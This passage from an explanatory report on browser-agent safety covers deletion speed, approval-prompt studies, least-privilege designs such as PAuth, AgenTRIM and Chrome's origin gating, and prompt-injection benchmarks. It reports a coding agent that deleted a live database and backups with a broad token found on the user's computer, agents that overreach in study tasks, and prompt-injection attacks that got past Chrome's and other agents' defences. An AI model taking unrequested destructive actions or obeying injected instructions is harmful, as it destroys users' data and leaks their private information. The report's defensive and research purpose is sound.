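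Agents also rarely looked for reasons to stop. When the evidence was in an email that the task didn't require them to open, one set-up opened it in 0% of runs and took the harmful action in 98.7%, while another opened it in 6% and took the harmful action in 92.7%. The researchers designed these tasks to contain a harm, so the figures don't show how often agents cause harm in everyday use.

### How much can an agent delete?

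A simple formula gives the size of the loss:

items lost = actions per minute × items per action × minutes until someone notices and stops it

Suppose an agent is wrongly deleting mail from an inbox of 20,000 messages, taking six seconds per action. All figures here are illustrative. Deleting one message takes one action. Deleting a page of 50 takes two, one to select the page and one to delete. Deleting everything takes three, because the agent must also extend the selection from the page to the whole inbox.

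| Method | Average items per action | Lost after 3 minutes | Lost after 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message at a time | 1 | 30 | 600 |
| One page at a time | 25 | 750 | 15,000 |
| "Select all" | About 6,667 | 20,000, all in the first 18 seconds | 20,000 |

A user who checks after three minutes instead of an hour saves 570 messages if the agent deletes them one at a time, but none if it uses "select all". Running the agent in four tabs at once would quadruple the loss in the first row, but bulk controls have a much larger effect.

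The formula also has an upper limit, because the agent can't delete more than it can reach. If the user had given it access only to a newsletter folder with 800 messages, it could have deleted only those 800, however late the user noticed.

A person can also click "select all" by mistake, but usually sees the number of selected messages and may wonder why it is so high.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

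The best-known fast deletion involved a coding agent, not a browser agent. PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its founder was using Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test environment. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a single command from the agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. By the founder's account, this took nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

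Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). The agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a deletion request. The token covered everything in the account, although Railway also offered narrower ones. The agent had treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else, though nobody had told it to delete a database.

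A browser agent may take about nine seconds over a single click, so the agent's speed hardly mattered. The damage was possible because one request could delete everything. Users who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletion requests sent directly by software took effect at once. If the agent had used the website, there would have been time to undo the deletion.

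Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from software. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) explains the change by comparing agents with people: "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." Railway had reason to stress the agent's behaviour, since its own system had carried out the deletion without a delay, but the delay protects against mistakes by people as well as agents.

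### What the user can undo

A delay like Railway's gives the user more time to react. If the agent uses "select all" and there is no undo, someone must stop it within 18 seconds, whereas a 48-hour undo period gives the user two days to notice.

Services differ, but these are common arrangements:

| Action | Usual way back | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Archive a message | Move it back to the inbox | No deadline |
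| Move a message to the trash | Restore it | When someone or the service empties the trash |
| Send an email | A brief "undo send" option on some services | Once the email has gone out |
| Place an order | Cancel it or ask for a refund | Depends on the seller |
| Empty the trash | Often none | Immediately |

An undo period protects the user only if the agent can't end it early. In most webmail accounts, the session that lets an agent move messages to the trash also lets it empty the trash. Undoing the agent's actions also takes work. If the agent has archived 600 messages alongside thousands the user archived on purpose, the user has to work out which ones to move back.

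Some harm doesn't fit the table. If an agent publishes a private post by mistake, the user can delete it, but the people who saw it will still know what it said.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible actions where the task allows, such as saving a draft instead of sending a message, or moving a file to the recycle bin instead of permanently deleting it. Abdelwahab similarly recommends that services make destruction slow and recovery fast. With these measures, the user still has a role but can be slow and occasionally inattentive.

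### Would users rather be asked?

The obvious safeguard for irreversible actions is to ask the user to confirm them first. If that works, the user can prevent the loss instead of having to stop it partway.

Users seem to want this. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer-science undergraduates five tasks to complete with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. The students used it to find a payment deadline in a folder, write and send an email to a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check which version of an assignment to submit. The files were made up and the email account was for testing. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several measures.

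| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check a submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students called this the riskiest part of the task. Most still thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers use the term *delegation regret* for a user's unhappiness that the agent acted without approval, even if it did the job well. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it.

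Delegation regret also appeared in a small way in the schedule task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them. When asked what safeguards they wanted, 15 of the 20 chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts.

The researchers had rated the submission check as the task with the highest stakes, yet it produced the least demand for approval. They suggest that users worry most about irreversible actions that other people can see. That is plausible, but the submission check also gave students little to approve, because the agent only identified a file and the student kept the final decision. The sample was also small and unusually comfortable with technology.

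The study implies that a user's initial instruction may not settle what they will accept at the end, so a confirmation just before sending can be useful even when the request clearly included sending. But users who want this prompt may not read it carefully, so they may not be a reliable safeguard.

### When people stop reading the prompts

The strongest evidence against frequent permission prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of them. Anthropic was using this figure to promote an alternative. Most of the requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness.

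Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, which replaces these prompts with an automatic check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and its announcement omits how often the automatic check blocks safe commands. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% is very low, and the decline over a session is what one would expect if people get used to clicking "yes".

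Users also choose to go without approval prompts. The Decoder reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom.

People may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they are concerned about safety. Anthropic is moving most of its apps to auto mode by default, although it still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

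### An experiment with standing rules

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

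Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- **Approving every action:** participants allowed or refused each of the 18 actions.
- **Automatic check:** an AI model had approved eight actions in advance. Participants decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- **Own rules:** participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

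| Result | Every action | Automatic check | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automatic check, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most of the necessary actions in all three groups.

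The main reason was that most of the rules left the decision to the participants, who wrote 140 rules and chose "ask" for 114 of them, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules applied to 199 cases of overreach, and participants approved 133 of those. The "never" rules blocked 31 cases, and the "allow" rules let only 15 run automatically.

Every action in the private information category was overreach, so a rule of "never" would have blocked all of it without preventing any necessary work. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never", 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". Participants didn't know which actions would come up, so it was understandable to choose "ask" and decide later.

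Yan's results don't explain why the own-rules group approved so much when prompted. Part of the gap in approval rates may come from selection, because people who felt strongly could choose "never" and would then see no prompt. But selection can't explain why the group blocked less in total, since the total includes everything that "never" rules stopped.

Some of the overreach may also have been welcome. Almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, including 30 of the 34 people who approved every action. But when participants were prompted about an action they had said before the simulation that the assistant should never take, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

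The study has other weaknesses. No real money or messages were at risk, and the simulated day took only a few minutes. Yan recruited extra participants for the own-rules group after random assignment had ended, though the gap compared with approving every action was even larger in the original random sample, at 25.0 points. The three systems also differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show that writing rules makes people less careful.

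It does show that an "ask" rule relies on the user to stop an agent from overreaching. Even the group that saw a prompt for every action let through 40% of the overreach. People in all three groups felt highly in control, so a user's confidence in a permission system is poor evidence that it works.

### Which actions should need approval?

Yan's participants refused far more bad requests than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they read short descriptions in plain language and because seven of the 18 actions were overreach. A dangerous request is harder to spot when it arrives after dozens of harmless ones. This is a reason to save confirmations for actions the user can't undo or that affect other people, and to let the agent archive newsletters without asking. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* likewise suggests that low-risk navigation may need only a log and a check afterwards.

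A confirmation prompt also has to show the size of the action. "Delete the selected messages?" could refer to three messages or 20,000, and the user approves either with one click. For an email, the user needs to see the recipient and the text.

Fewer prompts also mean some harmful actions will go ahead without one. The software may classify an action wrongly, or a series of small reversible steps may add up to something serious. A mode that is supposed to ask first can also fail, as it did in Zenity's attack on Claude.

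### Stopping the agent and checking its work

While the agent is running, the user may be able to pause it or take over the browser. If the agent is deleting messages one at a time, at six seconds per action, a user who is watching can see the mistake and stop the agent after losing only a few messages.

Sending actions in groups makes it harder for a person to step in. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra sent about three actions at a time, and Kimi K3 sent about 13 in one set-up. If the stop button works only between groups, the agent may finish the current group before it stops.

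A work log lets the user check afterwards, but people miss errors there too. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, the participants worked for a large technology firm and could see each step the agent took, with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the basket contained only two.

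The researchers then designed a clearer display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve people who tested it found errors faster, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

People notice some kinds of mistakes much more readily than others. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise a coding agent. Participants readily identified faulty work when a test visibly failed, but when defects produced no warning, they often missed them and remained confident. The study didn't involve a browser, but web tasks can also fail silently. A user will probably notice an empty inbox within the 48 hours that a service like Railway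 allows for an undo, but may not notice that a museum ticket is for the wrong day until they arrive.

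## What would least privilege mean for an agent that may need any website?

Since people approve too much and miss errors afterwards, it would be safer to give the agent less access from the start. But least privilege, the principle Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, works best when somebody knows what access a program needs before it runs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an analyst can study an ordinary app's code to check whether it needs the permissions it requests. The access a browser agent needs depends on a request in everyday language, which the user makes only when the job begins and may change in a follow-up.

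Suppose a user asks an agent to "save last month's invoices from my mail to a Drive folder". The request names two websites, the user's mail and Drive. But the phone company's message links to a customer portal instead of attaching the invoice, so the agent needs a third site, and another supplier's link may lead to a fourth. Nobody could have listed these extra sites without reading the mail first.

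### What the invoice task needs

An agent in the user's signed-in browser starts with far more access than this job requires.

| | What the agent inherits | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Reading, sending and deleting any message, and changing settings | Finding and downloading last month's invoices |
| Google Drive | Opening, creating, changing, sharing and deleting any file | Creating new files in one folder |
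| Other sites | Whatever the user can do wherever they are signed in | Usually nothing, sometimes downloading an invoice |
| Duration | Until each session ends | A few minutes |

Limiting the agent to the mail site and Drive would protect the user's bank account, but the agent could still delete every message, email a contract to a stranger or share the whole Drive. In Rousseau's demonstration, Comet needed only Gmail and Drive to put a user's files in the trash.

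### Five levels of access

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels at which developers can narrow an agent's access. A *tool* here is any operation the software offers to the model, such as searching mail or uploading a file.

| Level | What it limits | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent can see | Mail search, download and Drive upload, but no sending, sharing or deleting |
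| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | Uploading only when there is an invoice to save |
| Argument | Which object, recipient or amount the tool may use | Only last month's messages and only the chosen folder |
| Data | How much information comes back to the model | The invoices, without the rest of the mailbox |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that renames the files gets those files and no access to mail |

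Giving the agent fewer tools is the simplest of these measures, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do with each remaining tool. With an upload tool that accepts any folder, the agent could put a private letter in a folder that the user shares with clients.

The tool list helps even less when the agent works on web pages, where its tools are clicking, typing and scrolling. The same click tool presses "Upload" and "Delete", so a useful limit has to distinguish between buttons. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that does this. For each page, a configuration file links buttons and other elements to an object, such as a month in a calendar, and an action, such as reading or creating. If the user hasn't granted the matching permission, the software hides the element before the agent sees the page.

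AC4A can treat "create" as a separate permission from "write", which covers changing and deleting. A user could therefore let the agent create files in the invoice folder without letting it delete any. Sharma and Grossman also imagine an agent that has to find time for a meeting and deletes existing calendar events to make room. It couldn't delete them without the "write" permission.

Somebody has to write and maintain these files, though, and any element a file doesn't mention stays visible. If a site added a delete button, the agent could use it until somebody updated the file.

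The delegation level matters when one agent hands part of a job to another. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent forwards the instruction to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the read-only limit. The second agent holds a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

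Permitted actions can also cause harm when combined. The invoice agent is allowed to read mail and create files in one folder. If the user shares that folder with a bookkeeper, a hostile message could lead the agent to save private correspondence there.

### Limits on time and quantity

Surapani and colleagues use the term *authorization decay* for permission that was right when the user gave it but has since become excessive or unclear, for example because the agent has finished the task. An expiry time is only a partial solution. A one-hour token remains valid for 55 minutes after a five-minute job, and it may expire before a longer job is done. It is better to end the permission when the task ends and cap how many times the agent can use it.

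For the invoices, the software could count the matching attachments, say 14, and allow at most 14 uploads. The cap should be on files, not clicks, because "select all" lets one click affect thousands of items.

### When deletion is part of the job

The invoice task is a favourable case, because the agent can do all of it without deleting or sharing anything. If the user says "tidy my Drive" instead, deletion is within the request, and an agent that can't delete can do only part of the job. Sharing can stay off, but the protection against wrong deletions has to come from other limits:

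- **Quantity:** the agent may remove at most 50 files before the user looks at the result.
- **Which files:** the agent may touch only the downloads folder, or only files that nobody has opened for two years.
- **Permanence:** the agent may move files to the trash but not empty it.

A cap of 50 deletions still lets the agent delete 50 files by mistake, and one of them may be the only copy of something important, like the passwords that coding agents deleted in Qu and colleagues' tests. A rule based on age would let it delete old photographs as well as old junk. The limit on permanent deletion is the most useful of the three, because nobody has to know in advance which files matter, but it works only if the user notices the loss before the service empties the trash.

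### Turning a request into a scope

Few users would fill in all these limits for every errand, so researchers have tried to derive them from the request. *ceLLMate* (2025) describes a system for browser agents that does this in two stages. First, a language model receives only the user's request and predicts which sites the agent will need. Then, for each site, it picks the smallest set of ready-made policies that allows the task. The user confirms the choice, and the policies apply for the rest of the session.

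The first stage works better when the request names the site, as in "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon", because otherwise the model has to guess which site to use. The invoice request names Drive but includes nothing that points to the phone company's portal, so the agent would have to skip that invoice or ask for wider access.

### PAuth: checking the exact action

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more precise approach, PAuth, to replace OAuth, the standard behind many connectors' permission lists. With an ordinary OAuth permission, a user can allow an agent to make transfers but can't limit it to one transfer of $100 to Bob. A ceiling of $500 would still let the agent pay $499 when the user had said $100. Some amounts also aren't known when the user gives permission.

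In the researchers' example, a user with a Citi credit card asks the agent to pay off a quarter of the balance from a Chase account, but only if the balance is above $1,000. PAuth handles this request as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the request so that the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program. Ordinary software then works out from the program what the bank should expect. Chase expects a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the balance, provided that the balance is over $1,000.
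3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200, signed together with a record of how it produced the figure.
4. The agent tells Chase to pay Citi $300 and attaches the signed balance. Chase checks the signature, repeats the calculation and accepts the payment.

If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay somebody else, Chase asks the user. This works even if an attacker controls the agent completely, as long as the user's request was translated correctly. The model that translates the request has no access to web pages or messages, so a prompt injection in them can't reach it.

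Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, workplace messaging, office work, travel and shopping. They wrote fuller versions of some original tasks that left out details. They also made 634 requests that fell outside the tasks, for example by changing an amount or a recipient.

| Wording of the tasks | Completed without asking the user | Off-task requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
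| Fully specified | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

"Blocked" here means that the user gets a prompt, so a user who approves everything would still let the harmful request through. PAuth's advantage is that prompts should be rare when the user's request is complete, and each one shows the exact amount and recipient. Of the 100 tasks, 44 required at least three operations, and without PAuth a careful user would have to check every operation.

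In the 29 tasks that led to prompts, the request was incomplete or referred to information stored elsewhere. One task was to update a rent payment, but the request didn't give the new amount. The invoice request would probably lead to prompts too, because it doesn't name the folder and deciding which messages count as invoices takes judgement. The agent could first find the 14 invoices, then submit a new request listing them for the user to check once. That would save 13 prompts, but the user would have to read the list carefully.

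PAuth checks requests between programs, so it suits connectors better than clicks on a web page. It also requires each service, or a trusted intermediary, to run the check.

### AgenTRIM: narrowing access at each step

*AgenTRIM*, by Betser, Bose and colleagues at Fujitsu (2026), describes a different approach that needs no help from the services. The software first sorts an agent's tools into low-risk ones, which only read, and high-risk ones, which change something.

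At each step, the agent proposes the tools it wants to use. If they are all low-risk, it keeps access to every low-risk tool. If they are all high-risk, it gets only the ones it proposed. If it proposes both kinds, the high-risk actions have to wait. A separate model then approves or rejects each high-risk action, using a short summary of the task and its progress. This model doesn't see the agent's reasoning, which an attacker may have influenced.

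In the invoice task, the agent could search and read mail freely, while the second model would check each upload. The second model should reject any deletion, since saving invoices doesn't require one. For a request like "tidy my Drive", it would have to judge whether each file was rubbish, and the request would give it little guidance.

Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM with GPT-4o, by now an old model, on 97 harmless tasks and 629 versions containing a prompt injection. These are the results for the style of attack that worked best against the unprotected agent:

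| Measure | Without AgenTRIM | With AgenTRIM |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 24.3% | 2.3% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 71.1% | 77.1% |
| Tasks completed, under attack | 60.4% | 69.2% |
| Time per task | 4.9 s | 8.8 s |

The cost roughly doubled. The higher completion rate is surprising for a system that takes access away. It probably comes from the progress summaries, which make the agent less likely to repeat a step. With a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, the completion rate without an attack fell from 67.4% to 66.0%.

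Most of the attacks that still succeeded used read-only tools. One injected instruction was to visit a different website, and the agent followed it in about half of the 21 tasks that contained it. This is a serious weakness in a browser agent because opening a web address can send private data to the site's owner. Reading mail can also expose password-reset links. But when the researchers labelled every tool high-risk, the agent completed far fewer tasks.

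### Measuring what an agent can really do

A narrow limit does little if the agent can reach the same result another way, as Atlas did when it ordered through Amazon's own assistant. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find such gaps by examining results instead of permissions.

Researchers listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of credentials. For each one, they worked out the smallest group of participants that could bring it about. A participant could be the agent, the user or a second model that reviews requests. They applied this to 13 settings of three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, none of which is a browser agent.

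The method's two main measures for each setting are the number of possible outcomes and the average number of participants an outcome requires. When Codex asks for approval, 597 outcomes are possible. The agent can bring about 318 alone, and the other 279 also need the user, so the average is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597, or 1.47.

| Setting | Outcomes possible | Outcomes that need approval | Average participants |
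|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 279 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 473 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 7 | 1.01 |

The names of the settings are a poor guide to what they allow. "Full Access" adds only two outcomes in Codex, but it lets the agent achieve all 599 alone. OpenCode's Plan setting blocks the ordinary tool for editing files, but the agent can still edit them by typing commands, so Plan allows the same outcomes as Build. Gemini's Plan setting removes the command line as well, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

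Sub-agents often receive the main agent's full authority. OpenCode's Explore sub-agent, which is for looking through code, can bring about all 537 outcomes by itself. Adding such a sub-agent means one more agent could do damage, and it doesn't provide another check.

In the invoice task, hiding Drive's delete button achieves little if the agent can still delete the file with a keyboard shortcut or through a connector.

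Chen and colleagues measure which outcomes are possible and weight them all equally, regardless of how likely or harmful each one is. They also count a user who approves everything as a full participant. A setting that scores well may therefore offer little protection in practice.

### When the request is vague or manipulated

The main objection to deriving a scope from a request is that the scope can be no better than the request. Surapani and colleagues warn that a request may be ambiguous, and that an attacker may manipulate it so the system grants more than the user intended. Even without manipulation, a system that faithfully followed the open-ended request in Rousseau's demonstration might have allowed the deletions.

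Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem. Under OAuth, even a clear request to send Bob $100 gives the agent permission to make any transfer, and PAuth fixes that. They are right, but users who make vague requests still need another solution.

The agent could state how it interprets the task before it starts, so that the user approves one plan instead of many small steps. Users may also give a plan more thought, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual requests. But approving a plan like "I will remove files you no longer need" is useless unless the user can see which files the agent means.

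Sharma and colleagues also argue that PAuth's mistakes are mostly safe, because it refuses by default. A bad translation would let a theft through only if it happened to match the account number the attacker chose. When a request is vague, PAuth usually lacks a value to compare and asks the user, so vagueness leads to more prompts rather than wider access. By contrast, in one of AC4A's modes, a model infers the missing permissions and grants them without asking. Sharma and Grossman call this mode "YOLO" and describe it as not secure at all.

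Manipulation is easier to prevent if the system sets the scope before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. PAuth's translation and the first stage of *ceLLMate* work this way. But a scope fixed at the start can't include the phone company's portal, which the agent discovers only by reading the mail. If the system widens the scope because of a link in a message, anyone who can email the user can propose a new site.

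Villa and Tan (2026), in *Prismata*, accept that their system must examine pages containing hostile text, and try to limit the harm from its mistakes. The system labels each part of a page with a permission level and hides content or restricts the agent's actions accordingly. Labels can only lower a permission, so a hostile page can't cause the system to grant more. They report that this substantially reduced the success of published attacks while the agent remained useful for ordinary tasks.

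A labelling system still can't determine whether the user would want the agent to visit the phone company's portal. The agent can ask the user, or it can leave that invoice out and tell the user at the end.

### What narrow access costs

Surapani and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate least privilege for agents. They recommend measuring not only the attacks prevented but also wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users.

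Wrong refusals are hard to avoid when nobody knows the full task in advance. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that policy errors can break legitimate functions, and that narrow permissions can complicate a workflow and make the agent less autonomous. If the invoice agent may read only messages with "invoice" in the subject line, it will miss a supplier's email titled "Your March statement". Unless the agent reports what it couldn't open, the user may not find out until the accounts are due.

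AgenTRIM made each task take about 1.8 times as long, which hardly matters when the agent is collecting invoices in the background. Translation in PAuth cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model, but every service involved has to pay for its own translation.

PAuth also reduces privacy. Each service has to receive the whole request to work out its own part, so a bank would learn about any unrelated errand the user included in the same message.

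The burden on the user is the hardest drawback to reduce. If the system asks about every new supplier's site, the user may start approving requests without reading them, or grant broad permission to make the prompts stop. If it blocks new sites without asking, some invoices will be missing from the folder.

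## Which limits can the browser enforce, and what do they cost?

The browser can enforce some limits without asking the user or relying on the model. It loads every page and carries out every click, so its code can block an action whatever the model outputs. But it is hard to write a rule that blocks harmful actions without also blocking much of the agent's legitimate work.

### Rules in code and rules in training

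To keep an agent away from the user's bank, its maker could train the model not to open banking sites, or have the browser block any address on a list. The two approaches behave the same in ordinary use. But if text on a hostile page makes the model act as though the user wants a transfer, the trained model may open the bank's site. The browser would still block a listed site, because the code that checks the list never reads the hostile page.

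Outsiders often can't tell which kind of limit a product has. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's early trials, Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included an embedded page in its summaries, but it never did in their later, official tests. The inconsistency led them to suspect that the model was omitting the content because of its training, in which case a better-worded request might have revealed it.

Limits enforced in code can fail too. A list can omit a site, and Zenity twice got past Comet's block on local files by writing their addresses differently. But once the browser's maker has fixed a gap like that, an attacker can't reopen it by rephrasing a message.

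Many limits rely on a model to make a judgement and on the browser to enforce it. Their security depends on whether an attacker's text can reach the model.

### How Chrome limits its agent

Google published a mixed design like this in December 2025. The next month it launched auto browse, which lets Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026).

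*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins for each session. The agent may only read *read-only* origins, but it may read, click and type on *read-writable* ones. If it were adding ingredients from a recipe site to a basket at a grocer's site, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocer's read-writable. If a comment under the recipe contained a prompt injection, the agent could carry data only to the grocer's site. The model would never receive an advertisement on the recipe page, because the advertiser's origin would be in neither set.

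When the agent proposes a new origin, a gating function checks whether the site is relevant to the task. The function doesn't read web content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. The same check applies when a page, rather than the agent, tries to send the browser to a new origin. A fixed rule also limits web addresses written by the model to known, public ones, since a made-up address could contain private data that the site's owner would then receive.

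Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that Google doesn't explain how it determines relevance, or how well that process resists malicious input. In the invoice task, a good gate would admit the phone company's portal, but might also admit an attacker's site with a plausible name.

A separate model, the *User Alignment Critic*, then checks whether each action the agent proposes serves the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action. If it vetoes the action, the agent has to plan again, and after repeated failures the agent can hand control back to the user. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planning model, so, like AgenTRIM's second model, it may work poorly on vague requests such as tidying a Drive.

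Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals, or signs in with Google's password manager. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, payments and messages. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) gives contracts, financial transactions and mass emails as examples of where auto browse stops. Google tells business customers that auto browse is also designed to pause before sending a single email.

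| Limit in Chrome | What makes the decision | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt before a sensitive site | A fixed list | The list omits the site, or the user approves |
| Prompt before a sign-in | The browser | The user is already signed in, or approves |
| Relevant origins only | A gate that doesn't read pages | The gate misjudges a site, or the harm happens on a relevant one |
| Check on each action | A model that doesn't read pages | The description looks harmless |
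| Pause before a purchase or message | Fixed rules and models | The software doesn't recognise the action, or the user approves |
| Scan for prompt injection | A model that reads the page | It misses the injection |

An attacker has to get past several of these limits at once, which is harder than deceiving one model. It is still possible, as Zenity's attack on Gemini in Chrome deleted a user's live servers. Google has since patched the flaw.

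Google pays researchers up to $20,000 for breaking these defences. According to The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025), qualifying attacks include those that act without confirmation or extract sensitive data without giving the user an effective chance to refuse. Google therefore treats the user's approval as part of the security boundary, but that part is weak because people readily approve prompts.

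### Has Chrome added the read-only set?

The first release tracked only the read-writable set. Parker explains that Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them. There is no public sign that Google has since added the read-only set.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Chrome with Gemini still read embedded pages from other origins. Their test doesn't settle whether Chrome limits which origins the agent can read, because they had asked about the page and Chrome might have treated the embedded part as relevant. Berschadski's August 2026 restatement of the design mentions limiting the agent to relevant origins but not a separate set for reading.

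The source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, gives more detail. When the agent is about to move to another page, the browser works through these checks:

1. It consults the employer's lists of allowed and blocked sites, if there are any, and then Google's own safety lists. A match decides the matter.
2. It lets the agent continue if the new page has the same origin as the current one.
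3. If the site is on the sensitive list, it asks the user, unless the user has already confirmed that site during the task.
4. It lets the agent continue to any other origin already approved for the task.
5. It can refer a new origin to Google's server or to the user, but only if a certain setting is on.

The setting in step 5 is off by default in Chromium, so the browser lets the agent go to any new site that isn't sensitive or blocked. A trial mode, also off by default, asks the server about a new site but only logs the response.

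The Chrome that people use may still have a working gate despite these defaults, because Google can change such settings remotely and may judge relevance on its servers before an instruction reaches the browser. The code handles a set of "writable" origins, but the part that runs the agent's tasks has no matching read-only set. Parker presents the design as something people can audit within the browser, but for now outsiders can inspect only how the browser enforces a decision, not how Google judges relevance on its servers.

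Chrome already has much of what a read-only set would need. According to Chromium's documentation, the browser tags extracted page content with its origin and leaves each feature to decide how to handle content from other origins. Chromium's code can also redact frames from other sites in screenshots, but only as part of a screenshot method that is off by default.

### How SOPBench tests the boundary between sites

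In June 2026, Wang and colleagues measured how often agents carry private data from one site to another, then built a browser check to stop it. Their benchmark, SOPBench, pairs ten kinds of private page, such as bank accounts, mailboxes, insurance records and pharmacy orders, with five sites where a leak could do harm. Those sites are X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most pages are imitations generated by a language model, so no real data was at risk.

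In a typical run, the user first gives the agent a task on a private page, such as one involving an order. The user then gives it a harmless task on the second site, such as replying to a post, where an attacker has planted an instruction to include the private details in the reply. On Google Forms the attacker owns the whole page, while on a site like Reddit the attacker controls only a post or comment. The researchers counted a run as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted, so the figures exclude partial leaks.

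The researchers wrote one set of attacks by hand. For another set, one language model repeatedly revised the attack while a second scored the results. The table shows the average violation rates for BrowserOS, an open-source agent browser, running GPT-5.4.

| Destination | Handwritten attacks | Automatically refined attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 20% | 54% |
| Discord | 45% | 64% |
| X | 54% | 69% |

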